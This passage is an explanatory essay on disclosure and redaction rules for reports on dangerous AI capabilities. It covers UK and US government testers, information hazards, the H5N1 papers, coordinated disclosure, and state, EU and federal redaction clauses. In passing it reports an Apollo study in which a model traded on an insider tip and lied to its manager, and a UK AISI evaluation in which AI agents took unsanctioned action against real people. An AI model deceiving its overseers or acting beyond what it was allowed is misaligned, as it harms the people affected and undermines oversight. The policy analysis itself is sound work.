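# Disclosure rules for government and third-party reports on dangerous AI capabilities

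## The reports, their authors and their readers

Frontier models are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The companies that train them (developers), independent research groups and a few government bodies test them for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, and write reports on what they find. The public can read some of these reports in full and others in part, while the rest stay with the developer or inside a ministry. At the end of 2026, a few statutes, a larger number of voluntary agreements and the authors' own habits determine who can read each report.

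A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, and how well. AI Safety Institute (2024), as the British government's testing body was then called, listed four techniques. Testers can give the model an automated set of questions, which provides a broad but shallow picture of its strengths. In red-teaming, experts spend time with the model, probing for dangerous abilities and trying to break its safeguards. Uplift studies compare what a person with bad intentions could do with the model's help to what the same person could do with existing tools such as web search. Agent evaluations give the model a goal and some tools, such as a web browser, and let it work through many steps alone.

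For example, the same body published an early result in which the accuracy of language models on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Those two figures show that models had improved a great deal without revealing any microbiology.

### The two government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) started work in November 2023. It took its present name in February 2025, when Kyle (2025), then the minister responsible, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better fitted its focus on risks with security implications. UK AISI said in mid-2026 that it had £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, and that it tested leading models before release. Responsibility for it has since passed from the science department to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, under a July 2026 plan set out in the UK government's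 *AI to power change at the heart of government*.

The UK AI Security Institute can warn of risks it finds in its evaluations, but it has no power to give orders, so others have to act on its warnings. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere work with it under memoranda of understanding with the government. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that when an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. In a May 2026 debate, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, another MP, Anneliese Dodds, complained that the institute's pre-release analysis had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images.

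The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By November 2026, the new name on its official NIST page was *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks.

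Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million ($10 million from Congress, the rest from a loan spread over two years) and UK AISI's at almost six times as much. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* counts only the $10 million, which it puts at about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer also reports that nobody in the federal government or at the developers is legally required to listen to CAISI. CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

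### Four kinds of report

When a developer releases a frontier model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the tests it ran, the results and the safeguards it added. In a risk report, the developer uses the same sort of evidence to argue how much danger remains. Developers used to publish these documents entirely by choice, but California and the European Union now require the largest developers to publish or file similar accounts. A system card can also include other people's findings. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list vulnerabilities found by UK AISI but none from CAISI, according to Transformer.

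Third-party evaluators are organisations outside both the developer and the government that test a model or review the developer's claims. One of them, Apollo Research, put a language model in charge of a simulated share portfolio. The model acted on an insider tip 70% of the time and frequently lied to its manager about it. Apollo published a technical report, which the AI Safety Institute summarised for a wider audience. No federal law in the United States requires a third-party report. A draft bill in the House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, would require frontier companies to have a licensed auditor, but not to follow the auditor's recommendations. The Associated Press notes that developers can, for now, limit outside evaluators' access or do without them. The developer therefore routinely receives a third-party report, while other readers receive it largely on terms the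 developer has accepted.

A government evaluation comes from a body such as UK AISI or CAISI, and here too the developer of an unreleased model takes part by agreement. The developer gets feedback and officials get advice, but the public sees only some of the results. The AI Safety Institute said in 2024 that it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he asked Congress to clarify when sensitive information that companies voluntarily give agencies may become public. A company that doesn't know when its information may be made public has a reason to share less.

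An incident report covers something that has already gone wrong. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum's May 2026 workshop slides published by NIST, defines incident reporting as formally notifying a designated authority that a qualifying safety or security incident has occurred. Reports typically go one way, from company to authority, and are due within a set time. The slides distinguish this from information sharing, in which developers, researchers and governments continually exchange knowledge with one another, without a deadline. California and the EU require the largest developers to file incident reports.

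Authorities sometimes have incidents of their own. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a routine cyber evaluation in which AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and it published its own report on the incident. In August 2026 MLex, a regulatory news service, carried the institute's statement, including its admission that it had changed its evaluation protocols as a result.

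### The seven pieces of a report

Disputes over disclosure are usually about one part of a report rather than the whole. A report on dangerous capabilities has seven parts. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which concerns a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a short public example that shows them well.

UK AISI ran two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag. In cyber ranges, the model attacks a simulated network from inside. The main range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. UK AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

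| Piece | What it is | In the Mythos Preview evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conclusion | What the testers take the results to mean | Printed: the model can attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself once it has network access |
| Score | The measured result | Printed: full takeover in 3 of 10 attempts, 22 of 32 steps on average, 73% success on expert-level challenges |
| Threshold | The level of capability at which a rule, safeguard or designation begins to apply | Absent |
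| Method | How the testers ran the test | Printed in large part: numbers of attempts, computing budgets, known limits |
| Test items | The questions, puzzles or target systems | In outline only |
| Raw model outputs | The record of what the model wrote and did | Absent |
| Weaknesses found in safeguards | Ways to get past the protections on the model | Absent |

A score should appear with the conclusion drawn from it, because a score alone can overstate or understate what a model can do. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so UK AISI declined to say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The model failed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates industrial control equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure reveals little about its skill with industrial systems. Scores also go out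 of date. In further testing that UK AISI reported in May, a newer version of the same model finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the institute's researchers as cautioning against reading any single benchmark result as a precise measure of capability.

UK AISI published comparisons between models instead of a threshold. The best model averaged 22 steps, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Readers can rank the two models from these figures, but they cannot tell whether a score of 22 requires anyone to act. The omission is natural because UK AISI is not a regulator and has said it does not aim to designate any system as "safe". Still, outsiders cannot tell whether there is no threshold or whether officials have one and have not disclosed it.

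The method section discloses more than UK AISI's 2024 policy would suggest, since that policy was to keep details of its methodology confidential to prevent manipulation. The post gives the number of attempts for each model and the budget in tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes and that its users pay for. The ranges allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the model was still improving at that limit. The post omits the instructions to the model, but outsiders could still use what it disclosed. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, relays Drew Breunig's argument, based on the spending data, that if more tokens keep turning up more weaknesses, a defender has to outspend the attackers on looking for them. UK AISI had not drawn that conclusion in its post, and nobody could have checked it if the post had reported only the result "3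 out of 10".

UK AISI had a practical reason to withhold the test items, apart from any use they might have to an attacker. Models learn from widely available text, and a model that has seen the questions gets an inflated score. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale AI, which built a set of 600 chemistry questions with CAISI, gave this reason for withholding its data. Some details are published later, though. The April post refers readers to a paper for more detail on "The Last Ones", and when UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July, they added that the range has four subnets and roughly 20 hosts.

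An outsider would need the raw outputs to check the score. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. The booking may be correct, but only the full record of the agent's steps would reveal a serious mistake along the way. A full record of a successful attack on a network also shows readers, step by step, how to attack one.

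The Mythos Preview evaluation does not discuss safeguards. The Kimi K3 assessment reports in general terms that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations, but it does not describe a technique for bypassing them. Bypassing Kimi K3's safeguards may have required little technique, so there may have been little to withhold. For a better-protected model, publishing a working bypass method would reveal much more than a general statement that the safeguards failed.

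### Five ways to limit disclosure

An author who wants to keep part of a report from some readers can redact it, put it in an annex, summarise it, aggregate it or delay it.

Redaction removes a passage from an otherwise public document and normally leaves a visible gap, so readers can ask what was removed. An annex puts the passage in a separate part that only certain readers may open. For a classified annex, these are people with a security clearance or legislators entitled to access by their office. A summary replaces a long text with a shorter one. UK AISI describes its Mythos Preview post as a summary. The post doesn't show where anything was left out, so readers cannot tell whether UK AISI tested the model's safeguards and withheld the result, or never ran the test.

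Aggregation combines results from several models or incidents so that no company stands out. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines two years of testing in this way. On a smaller scale, the text of the Kimi K3 assessment gives a single average, 28.5 of the 32 steps, for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them. Because there are so few companies at the frontier, aggregation probably hides less than it would in an industry with many companies.

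A tester can delay publishing a finding until, for example, a fix is ready or the model is on sale. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before release. A tester with such access may know about a danger well before the public does. The harm from waiting depends on the model. UK AISI and CAISI published findings on Kimi K3 on 23 July, and its developer planned to let anyone download the model by 27 July. Nobody can recall a model after that, so a later warning would have been less useful.

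Each method sorts readers, and the readers have different decisions to make.

- The developer decides whether to release the model and which safeguards to repair first.
- A regulator, where one exists, decides whether the developer has met its legal duties and whether to step in.
- Legislators decide what powers and money to give the bodies that do the testing.
- Outside experts decide whether the finding is sound enough for other people to rely on.
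- The public, which includes everyone who runs a computer network, decides what to protect and how far to trust the people in charge.

Readers need different parts of a report depending on what they have to decide. UK AISI ended its evaluation by advising organisations to install security updates, control access and keep logs, and a hospital's IT manager can follow that advice after reading only the conclusion. Anthropic could not repair a safeguard without knowing exactly how a tester got round it. Outside experts need the method and often the raw outputs, which is nearly as much detail as the developer needs, but most of them have no contract with the developer and no security clearance.

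## When publishing a finding can cause harm

Outside experts need detail to check a finding, but an attacker could use some of the same detail. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) introduced the usual term for this sort of problem, "information hazard", which means a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

Bostrom, a philosopher, classified these hazards by the form the information takes. Some data are dangerous in themselves, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Sometimes a general idea is enough, because a well-prepared reader can work out the rest, and others can learn that something is possible from the news that somebody has done it. Information that is already public can still create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because an adversary who learns which of the countless ways to do harm worry experts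 most has less searching to do. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it, as when Peter Wright's *Spycatcher* became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### Dangerous, embarrassing or expensive

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard is broader than a safety argument requires. His catalogue also includes embarrassment, the loss of intellectual property to a competitor, and distress at bad news. True information can cause all of these harms, so a developer could call any of them an information hazard without lying. Redacting a finding on safety grounds requires the narrower kind that Bostrom calls an enemy hazard, in which an adversary becomes stronger by learning something.

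When a report embarrasses a developer, readers learn something true about the company, and nobody gets better at building weapons. Commercial losses mostly benefit rivals, and trade-secret law already protects against some of them. Public alarm is harder to classify. Frightened people sometimes do harmful things, but they also install security updates and press officials to act, and alarm is sometimes the right response to a true finding.

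Fear of embarrassment can weaken oversight, though. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's monetary policy committee, which found that members voiced less dissent once the Fed began publishing detailed transcripts. Evaluators who expect the public to read every draft may likewise hedge. That is a decent reason to keep drafts private, but it is separate from the risk of helping attackers.

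In practice, security and commercial reasons for withholding information are mixed together. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) advises developers to keep biology-specific training data private, citing misuse risks, proprietary concerns and attention hazards together. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* treats the security and competitive motives separately, which is more useful to anyone checking a redaction because a competitor's interest in data is not evidence that a terrorist could use it.

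### The safety argument and its weak points

The argument for withholding a detail has four premises:

1. The detail would help an attacker.
2. The attacker could not easily get it elsewhere.
3. Withholding it delays the harm by a useful amount of time.
4. The loss to defenders and overseers is smaller than the harm avoided.

People who work on computer security tend to start from the slogan "there is no security through obscurity", while people who work on military security tend to start from the opposite one, "loose lips sink ships". Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, reconciled the two by asking separately how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

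| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

Programmers who publish their code hope that strangers will find and fix its flaws, but an army that published a map of its minefields would learn very little from strangers' comments. Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, replied to Swire that people who favour disclosure don't want to disclose everything. This point applies to evaluation reports too, because a single report can contain passages from every cell of the table. The four premises therefore have to be tested on each passage separately.

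A published finding helps only attackers who are able to use it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. The zone includes people with almost no skill if the publication contains working attack code, and highly skilled people if it contains an insight that only a handful of leading scientists could have had. Anyone proposing a redaction therefore needs a particular attacker in mind. If a passage is useless to a novice and obvious to a state weapons laboratory, removing it is justified only if it would help attackers in between. AI may be enlarging that group, because a good model can explain a technical passage to a reader who could not follow it alone.

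Recorded cases of harm would be better evidence than this sort of reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum gives none in its brief and describes harm from reporting only as a possibility. But an attacker who had learnt something from a system card would have no reason to admit it, so a shortage of recorded cases would be weak evidence that publishing is safe.

Attackers can often get withheld information elsewhere. Swire points out that secrecy works best against a first attack and much less well when attackers can easily probe a defence many times and learn from each attempt, as they can with firewalls and mass-market software. The same is true of a chatbot on public sale, since anyone with an account can try many prompts, although the developer can close accounts that it catches. OpenAI faced a version of this problem in 2019, when it held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2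 for fear of mass-produced fake text. Two master's students at Brown University built and published a replica, partly to show that a determined attacker could do the same.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that withholding a finding can still slow down the many would-be attackers who have less talent and computing power than capable states, even though those states may well reproduce the work. They also reject the excuse that somebody else will publish soon anyway, and say researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

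**Is the delay useful?** Delaying publication helps defenders only if they use the time. A vendor can usually patch software within weeks and send the patch out automatically, though one objection to withholding a finding is that it takes away the pressure to make the fix. Other problems are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and there was no simple remedy short of replacing the locks. When defenders cannot fix a problem, withholding may only postpone the harm, but they would gain little from reading about it, and postponing a catastrophe is worth something. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of uranium enrichment research in the 1960s, which if published would have helped countries build bombs without helping anyone build a better bunker.

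Swire argues that disclosure helps defenders most when they are numerous, when nobody can reach them without also reaching attackers, and when nobody can order them to protect themselves. Organisations that have to install security updates fit this description well. Shevlane and Dafoe are more pessimistic about publishing AI research, because much AI misuse exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. They tentatively conclude that publishing will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases.

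However, their calculation leaves out overseers, and they acknowledge that it excludes benefits such as civilian control of science. The claim that overseers lose little is least convincing when the company they oversee makes it, because a company that controls the safety evidence can abuse that control. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) give examples in *STREAM (ChemBio)*: Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

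### The H5N1 papers

The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government, considered such a case in 2011 and 2012. Two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had produced mutations that allowed H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. The board reviewed their manuscripts in autumn 2011.

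The board wanted the world to know the main result, that the virus could adapt to spread between mammals, which nobody had been sure of until then. It asked the authors to leave out details that could enable direct misuse, and MDedge, a medical news site, reports that the concern was with the methods sections. Selected scientists would still have received the full information, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance on publishing*. The advice was not binding, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both studies, agreed with it, and *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back, as CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* describes.

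Both groups presented further data at a technical meeting the World Health Organization convened in February 2012, then revised their manuscripts. The board met again on 29 and 30 March. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that it voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

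The majority concluded that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air. They also thought that knowing the mutations could help health authorities watch for dangerous strains in the wild, and that redactions by the United States could damage the international cooperation that flu preparedness relies on. The six dissenters found Fouchier's manuscript "immediately and directly enabling". To them, the modified virus appeared as pathogenic as its parent. They also thought the benefits were unlikely to arrive soon, because existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

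The board was judging revised manuscripts and had new information, some of it unpublished, so the vote did not simply reverse its earlier decision. The board also said it would still object to details that enabled someone to build a virus with both properties. Even so, the vote should lower confidence in quick judgements that a passage is dangerous. Eighteen voting members had the full text, two days of discussion and access to the authors, and they still disagreed about whether Fouchier's methods would help an attacker.

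The board's first plan also depended on a way to give the full details to people with a legitimate need for them, and in March 2012 the board was still calling for one. It noted that many of the difficulties were legal. Without such a mechanism, the practical choice was to release the details to everyone or withhold them entirely. The US government also could not settle the matter alone. The NIH accepted the board's new advice on 20 April, but CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that the Dutch government was still using export-control law to stop Fouchier from sending his revised paper to *Science*.

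### Withholding with an end date

When delaying publication would help defenders, computer security has a routine called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately, gives it time to prepare a patch, and then publishes. The vendor gets a head start over attackers, and the prospect of publication gives it a reason to hurry. One of the Brown students told Shevlane and Dafoe that the delay is often only about a month, and criticised OpenAI for taking several months over GPT-2.

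The Frontier Model Forum recommends something similar for weaknesses that biological evaluations reveal in a model, but with a longer waiting period. At first, only those who need the information to act on it, such as the developer and national security agencies, should have it. It can be shared more widely once the developer has fixed the weakness or after a preset period (the Forum gives 12 months as an example). A longer period might make sense if the weakness is so fundamental to how the model works that superficial changes wouldn't remove it.

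The following example uses assumed numbers to illustrate how long an evaluator might need to withhold a finding. An evaluator finds a way to get dangerous help from a closed model, which people can use only through the developer's service. Without the published details, an attacker would need three months to find the same method. Open models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, are four months behind closed ones.

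The attacker can start in month zero if the evaluator publishes immediately, or in month three if the evaluator withholds the detail. In month four, an open model offers the same help, so the trick for getting it out of the closed model stops mattering. Withholding therefore delays the attacker by three months, the shorter of the time the detail would save and the time until the open model offers the same help. If the detail would have saved the attacker a full year, withholding would cause a delay of only four months. In both cases, a 12-month embargo would last at least eight months longer than it was useful.

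How much those three months help depends on what defenders can do in that time. If the developer repairs the weakness in the first month, the evaluator can publish then. If the only protection is for thousands of organisations to replace old equipment, three months may achieve very little. The example also assumes that the detail concerns one closed model. A trick that also works on open models becomes more dangerous in month four, when a capable open model is available and no developer can repair every downloaded copy.

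### Five kinds of finding

A bare score contains no instructions, so publishing it usually wouldn't help anyone cause harm. But it can mislead overseers if the report leaves out how the test worked. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI reported 59% for both its o3 model and the earlier o1, which looked like no progress. OpenAI had used an easier answer format than the one the test's designers later recommended. On the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Readers need to know the format to interpret the score, and disclosing both wouldn't help anyone make a virus. The difficult exception is a score that singles out a model as both capable and badly protected. The Frontier Model Forum advises against drawing undue attention to such a model, but it accepts naming one that is already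 publicly available, so that outside security experts can help.

A **jailbreak method** is a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Anyone can copy the text of a working jailbreak, so it helps even unskilled attackers. Others may find it independently, but the developer can often take useful steps before they do. The developer needs the exact text, while a legislator or a hospital needs to know that the safeguards failed, roughly how much effort it took and whether the developer has repaired them. This is a reason to withhold the text until the safeguards are repaired and publish the rest. The Forum would go further and share even the fact that an unnamed model is exploitable only within trusted networks. UK AISI and CAISI were more open about Kimi K3's safeguards. They were probably right, because a private warning would have protected few people once anyone could download the model.

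Coordinated disclosure best suits an **unpatched vulnerability** that a model finds in ordinary software during a test. The details become much less dangerous once the vendor issues a patch, though users who are slow to update remain exposed. AI gives the evaluator less time before an attacker discovers the flaw independently, because if one model found it in a routine test, other people's models probably can too. Before the patch, the evaluator can still publish the number of flaws, their severity and a date for releasing the details.

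The case for withholding is strongest for a **biological protocol**, meaning step-by-step laboratory instructions. There may be no vaccine or other defence to prepare in the meantime, so setting an end date has little purpose. The best objection is that the steps may already be in the scientific literature, or that the attacker lacks the laboratory skill to follow them. That objection is weaker if the model has corrected or assembled the steps, because the attacker may be unable to do that alone. Only a few specialists need to read the protocol to judge whether it would work, and everyone else can rely on their judgment.

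The **statement that a model has crossed a threshold** gives an attacker no method. Withholding it on safety grounds makes sense only if the news alone could help an attacker. The most plausible way is what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, where attackers learn which model to try or steal. If the model is on sale, they can discover what it can do by using it. If it is unreleased and poorly guarded, a short delay while the developer improves security might be defensible. But there is a strong case for publishing, because regulators, legislators and the public may all need to respond. Even the cautious Frontier Model Forum expects developers to share high-level information, such as the overall risk level, after a model crosses a threshold.

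The Forum adds that some experts want fuller disclosure when a developer claims that its model *lacks* a dangerous ability, since there should be little to hide. If developers followed this advice and also disclosed less about dangerous models, readers would soon learn to infer from a short report that a model is dangerous.

### Redacting the detail and keeping the finding

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria include how many questions a test contains, who graded the answers and how human experts performed. Developers may leave out sensitive details without losing marks if they give those details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party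 in the report.

The standard also calls for a sample question and answer from each test, and includes an invented example of how to redact them. The example leaves out the pathogen, the modification and the laboratory steps. It still shows what sort of task the model faced, that the answer included four protocol steps of about 600 words in total, and that the question was in the 54th percentile for difficulty. This gives a biologist some idea of whether the test was demanding, while giving an attacker almost nothing.

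Reed and colleagues compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard, which did not exist when the reports were published. None of the three contained a sample question. Anthropic described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons in such general terms that readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or make plans. Reed and colleagues think developers can generally redact an example and keep what readers need. Other omissions had no obvious link to safety. For instance, Google's report left out human scores on the virology test, which the other two included.

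Experts disagree about how much to publish on elicitation techniques, which testers use to find out what a model can do. These include giving the model extra tools or further training. A reader who doesn't know which techniques testers used cannot tell whether a poor result reflects a weak model or a weak test. STREAM asks developers to describe the techniques. The Frontier Model Forum would restrict the details to trusted networks because they might help an attacker get more out of the model, but it concedes that many experts favour publication. It suggests publishing the number of hours testers spent on elicitation or the general approach they took. That seems a reasonable compromise for most readers, though it would not let another laboratory repeat the test.

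STREAM, a reporting standard, warns that a report can satisfy it even if the underlying test is badly flawed. The third party's statement has a similar limit. It assures the public that someone else has seen the missing detail, but the value of that assurance depends on who the third party is and what they were free to say.

### The mosaic effect

Passages that are harmless alone can reveal sensitive information when readers combine them with each other or with other documents, which is called the mosaic effect. For example, if a report gives an average of 28 steps for two unnamed models, and the developer of one has already published its score of 26, readers can work out that the other scored 30. Similarly, if an evaluator removes a pathogen's name from a sample question, but its contractor's website names the only pathogen the contractor has written questions about, readers can identify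 the pathogen.

The mosaic effect is real, but it is also a very convenient excuse for withholding information. Someone who relies on it only has to show that a passage might become dangerous when combined with other facts. That could be true of almost any passage, and readers cannot disprove it because the other facts may be secret or not yet exist. A developer could use the same reasoning to remove the score, the number of questions and the date of the test.

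Anyone who proposes a redaction on mosaic grounds should have to identify the other pieces, explain how an attacker would get them and state what the combination would reveal. If necessary, they can disclose this only to a reviewer who can read the unredacted copy. The reviewer can then apply the four premises to the combination. In the example of the two averaged scores, the mosaic argument is sound, but the combination reveals only one company's test result, which is at most awkward for the company. In the pathogen example, the combination might be dangerous, and the evaluator should look for the piece that readers need least. Removing the name from the contractor's website may do more good than removing another paragraph from the report.

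Some combinations involve reports from several developers. Each developer sees its own unpublished drafts but not its rivals', so it cannot reliably spot these combinations before publication. A government institute that tests models from several companies is more likely to spot them.

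## What companies may redact, and how they must justify it

When developers first published risk reports, no American law specific to frontier AI limited what they could leave out. California became the first state to set such limits when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since adopted the law's redaction clause almost word for word, and a bill in Congress would adapt it.

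### California's SB 53

The act applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model. Large developers, with annual revenues above $500 million, must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They must also publish a framework setting out their procedures for assessing and reducing that risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

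AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the redaction clause. A developer that publishes one of these documents may make redactions that are necessary to protect:

- its own trade secrets
- its own cybersecurity
- public safety
- the national security of the United States.

The developer may also redact whatever federal or state law requires it to withhold. It must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", and keep the redacted information for five years.

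Because redactions must be "necessary," a developer would struggle to justify removing a whole passage if removing one name would make it safe. The developer must also explain its redactions, and may say less only where the explanation itself would endanger what the redaction protects.

The act does not give any official the right to read the unredacted version on request. The five-year rule preserves it as evidence in case the state's Attorney General sues, and a court could then presumably order the developer to hand it over. Only the Attorney General can bring such a case, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The penalty clause does not specifically mention bad redactions, so the Attorney General would have to argue that a report with unexplained gaps is not the "compliant document" the act requires. Smaller frontier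 developers must also explain their redactions, but the penalty clause covers only large ones.

A developer can also avoid the redaction clause by writing less. SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments, so a developer can leave a finding out of the summary instead of redacting it. The clause then doesn't require the developer to explain the omission or keep the omitted passage. The main limit is a separate ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. This creates a bad incentive to publish vague reports, because a developer that includes more detail may have more redactions to justify.

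### New York, Illinois, Brussels and Congress

New York considered a stronger rule and dropped it. The governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, having already negotiated changes with lawmakers. That version required large developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division, and to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). She signed the amended act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

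The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains neither duty and uses California's redaction clause instead. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) summarises the duty to explain redactions as applying "where possible", which is looser than the act's own words. "Where possible" could excuse a developer whose lawyers ran out of time to write a justification, but the act's wording does not.

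The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) kept the annual audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it complies with the act's rules on frameworks and transparency. The auditor may see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy.

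The developer therefore decides which parts of the auditor's criticism to redact. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted version. If they ask for access to the report, the act entitles them only to a copy "with redactions". But another clause exempts "any unredacted version" in their possession from freedom-of-information requests. Legislators apparently expected officials to obtain full copies, perhaps through voluntary disclosure or a lawsuit, but did not give them an express right to do so.

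The European Union relies more on officials to read the reports. Developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories give their full model reports to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, and may redact them only where national security law requires it. They also publish a summary if the public needs one to assess or reduce systemic risk, the act's term for large-scale harm from these models. They may remove material from the summary to keep safeguards effective or to protect sensitive commercial information, and they do not have to justify each removal to the public. Article 78 of the act requires officials to protect the trade secrets and other confidential business information they receive. European officials can therefore read much more than Californian officials, but the European public has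 less right to know why something is missing.

The federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is still a bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was introduced and referred to House committees on 23 July 2026, with no later action as of September. The office of its lead sponsor, Rep. Jay Obernolte, presents it as a single national standard that would prevent differing state rules, so its wording also matters to companies that now follow California's.

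The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains two redaction rules. One, in Section 4, covers both the reports developers publish about themselves and their annual compliance audits. It drops California's requirement that redactions be "necessary", which makes redaction easier, but it also drops the exception that lets a developer explain its redactions less fully. The developer must send an unredacted copy to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

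Section 5 covers developers that, over three years, had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. A licensed outside organisation would assess their risk controls at least every six months and send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The public version could omit only what is "reasonably necessary" to protect the listed interests. Officials could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they considered too broad.

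Both sections add a new ground for redaction, which is to protect a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". This clearly covers the design of a filter that blocks dangerous requests. A developer might also use it to remove the finding that the filter works badly, and readers need that finding far more than they need the design.

Two clauses in Section 4 also need to be reconciled. One gives officials who ask for a compliance audit only the redacted report, while the other requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

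| Rule | Grounds allowed | Justification owed | Who holds the unredacted copy | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
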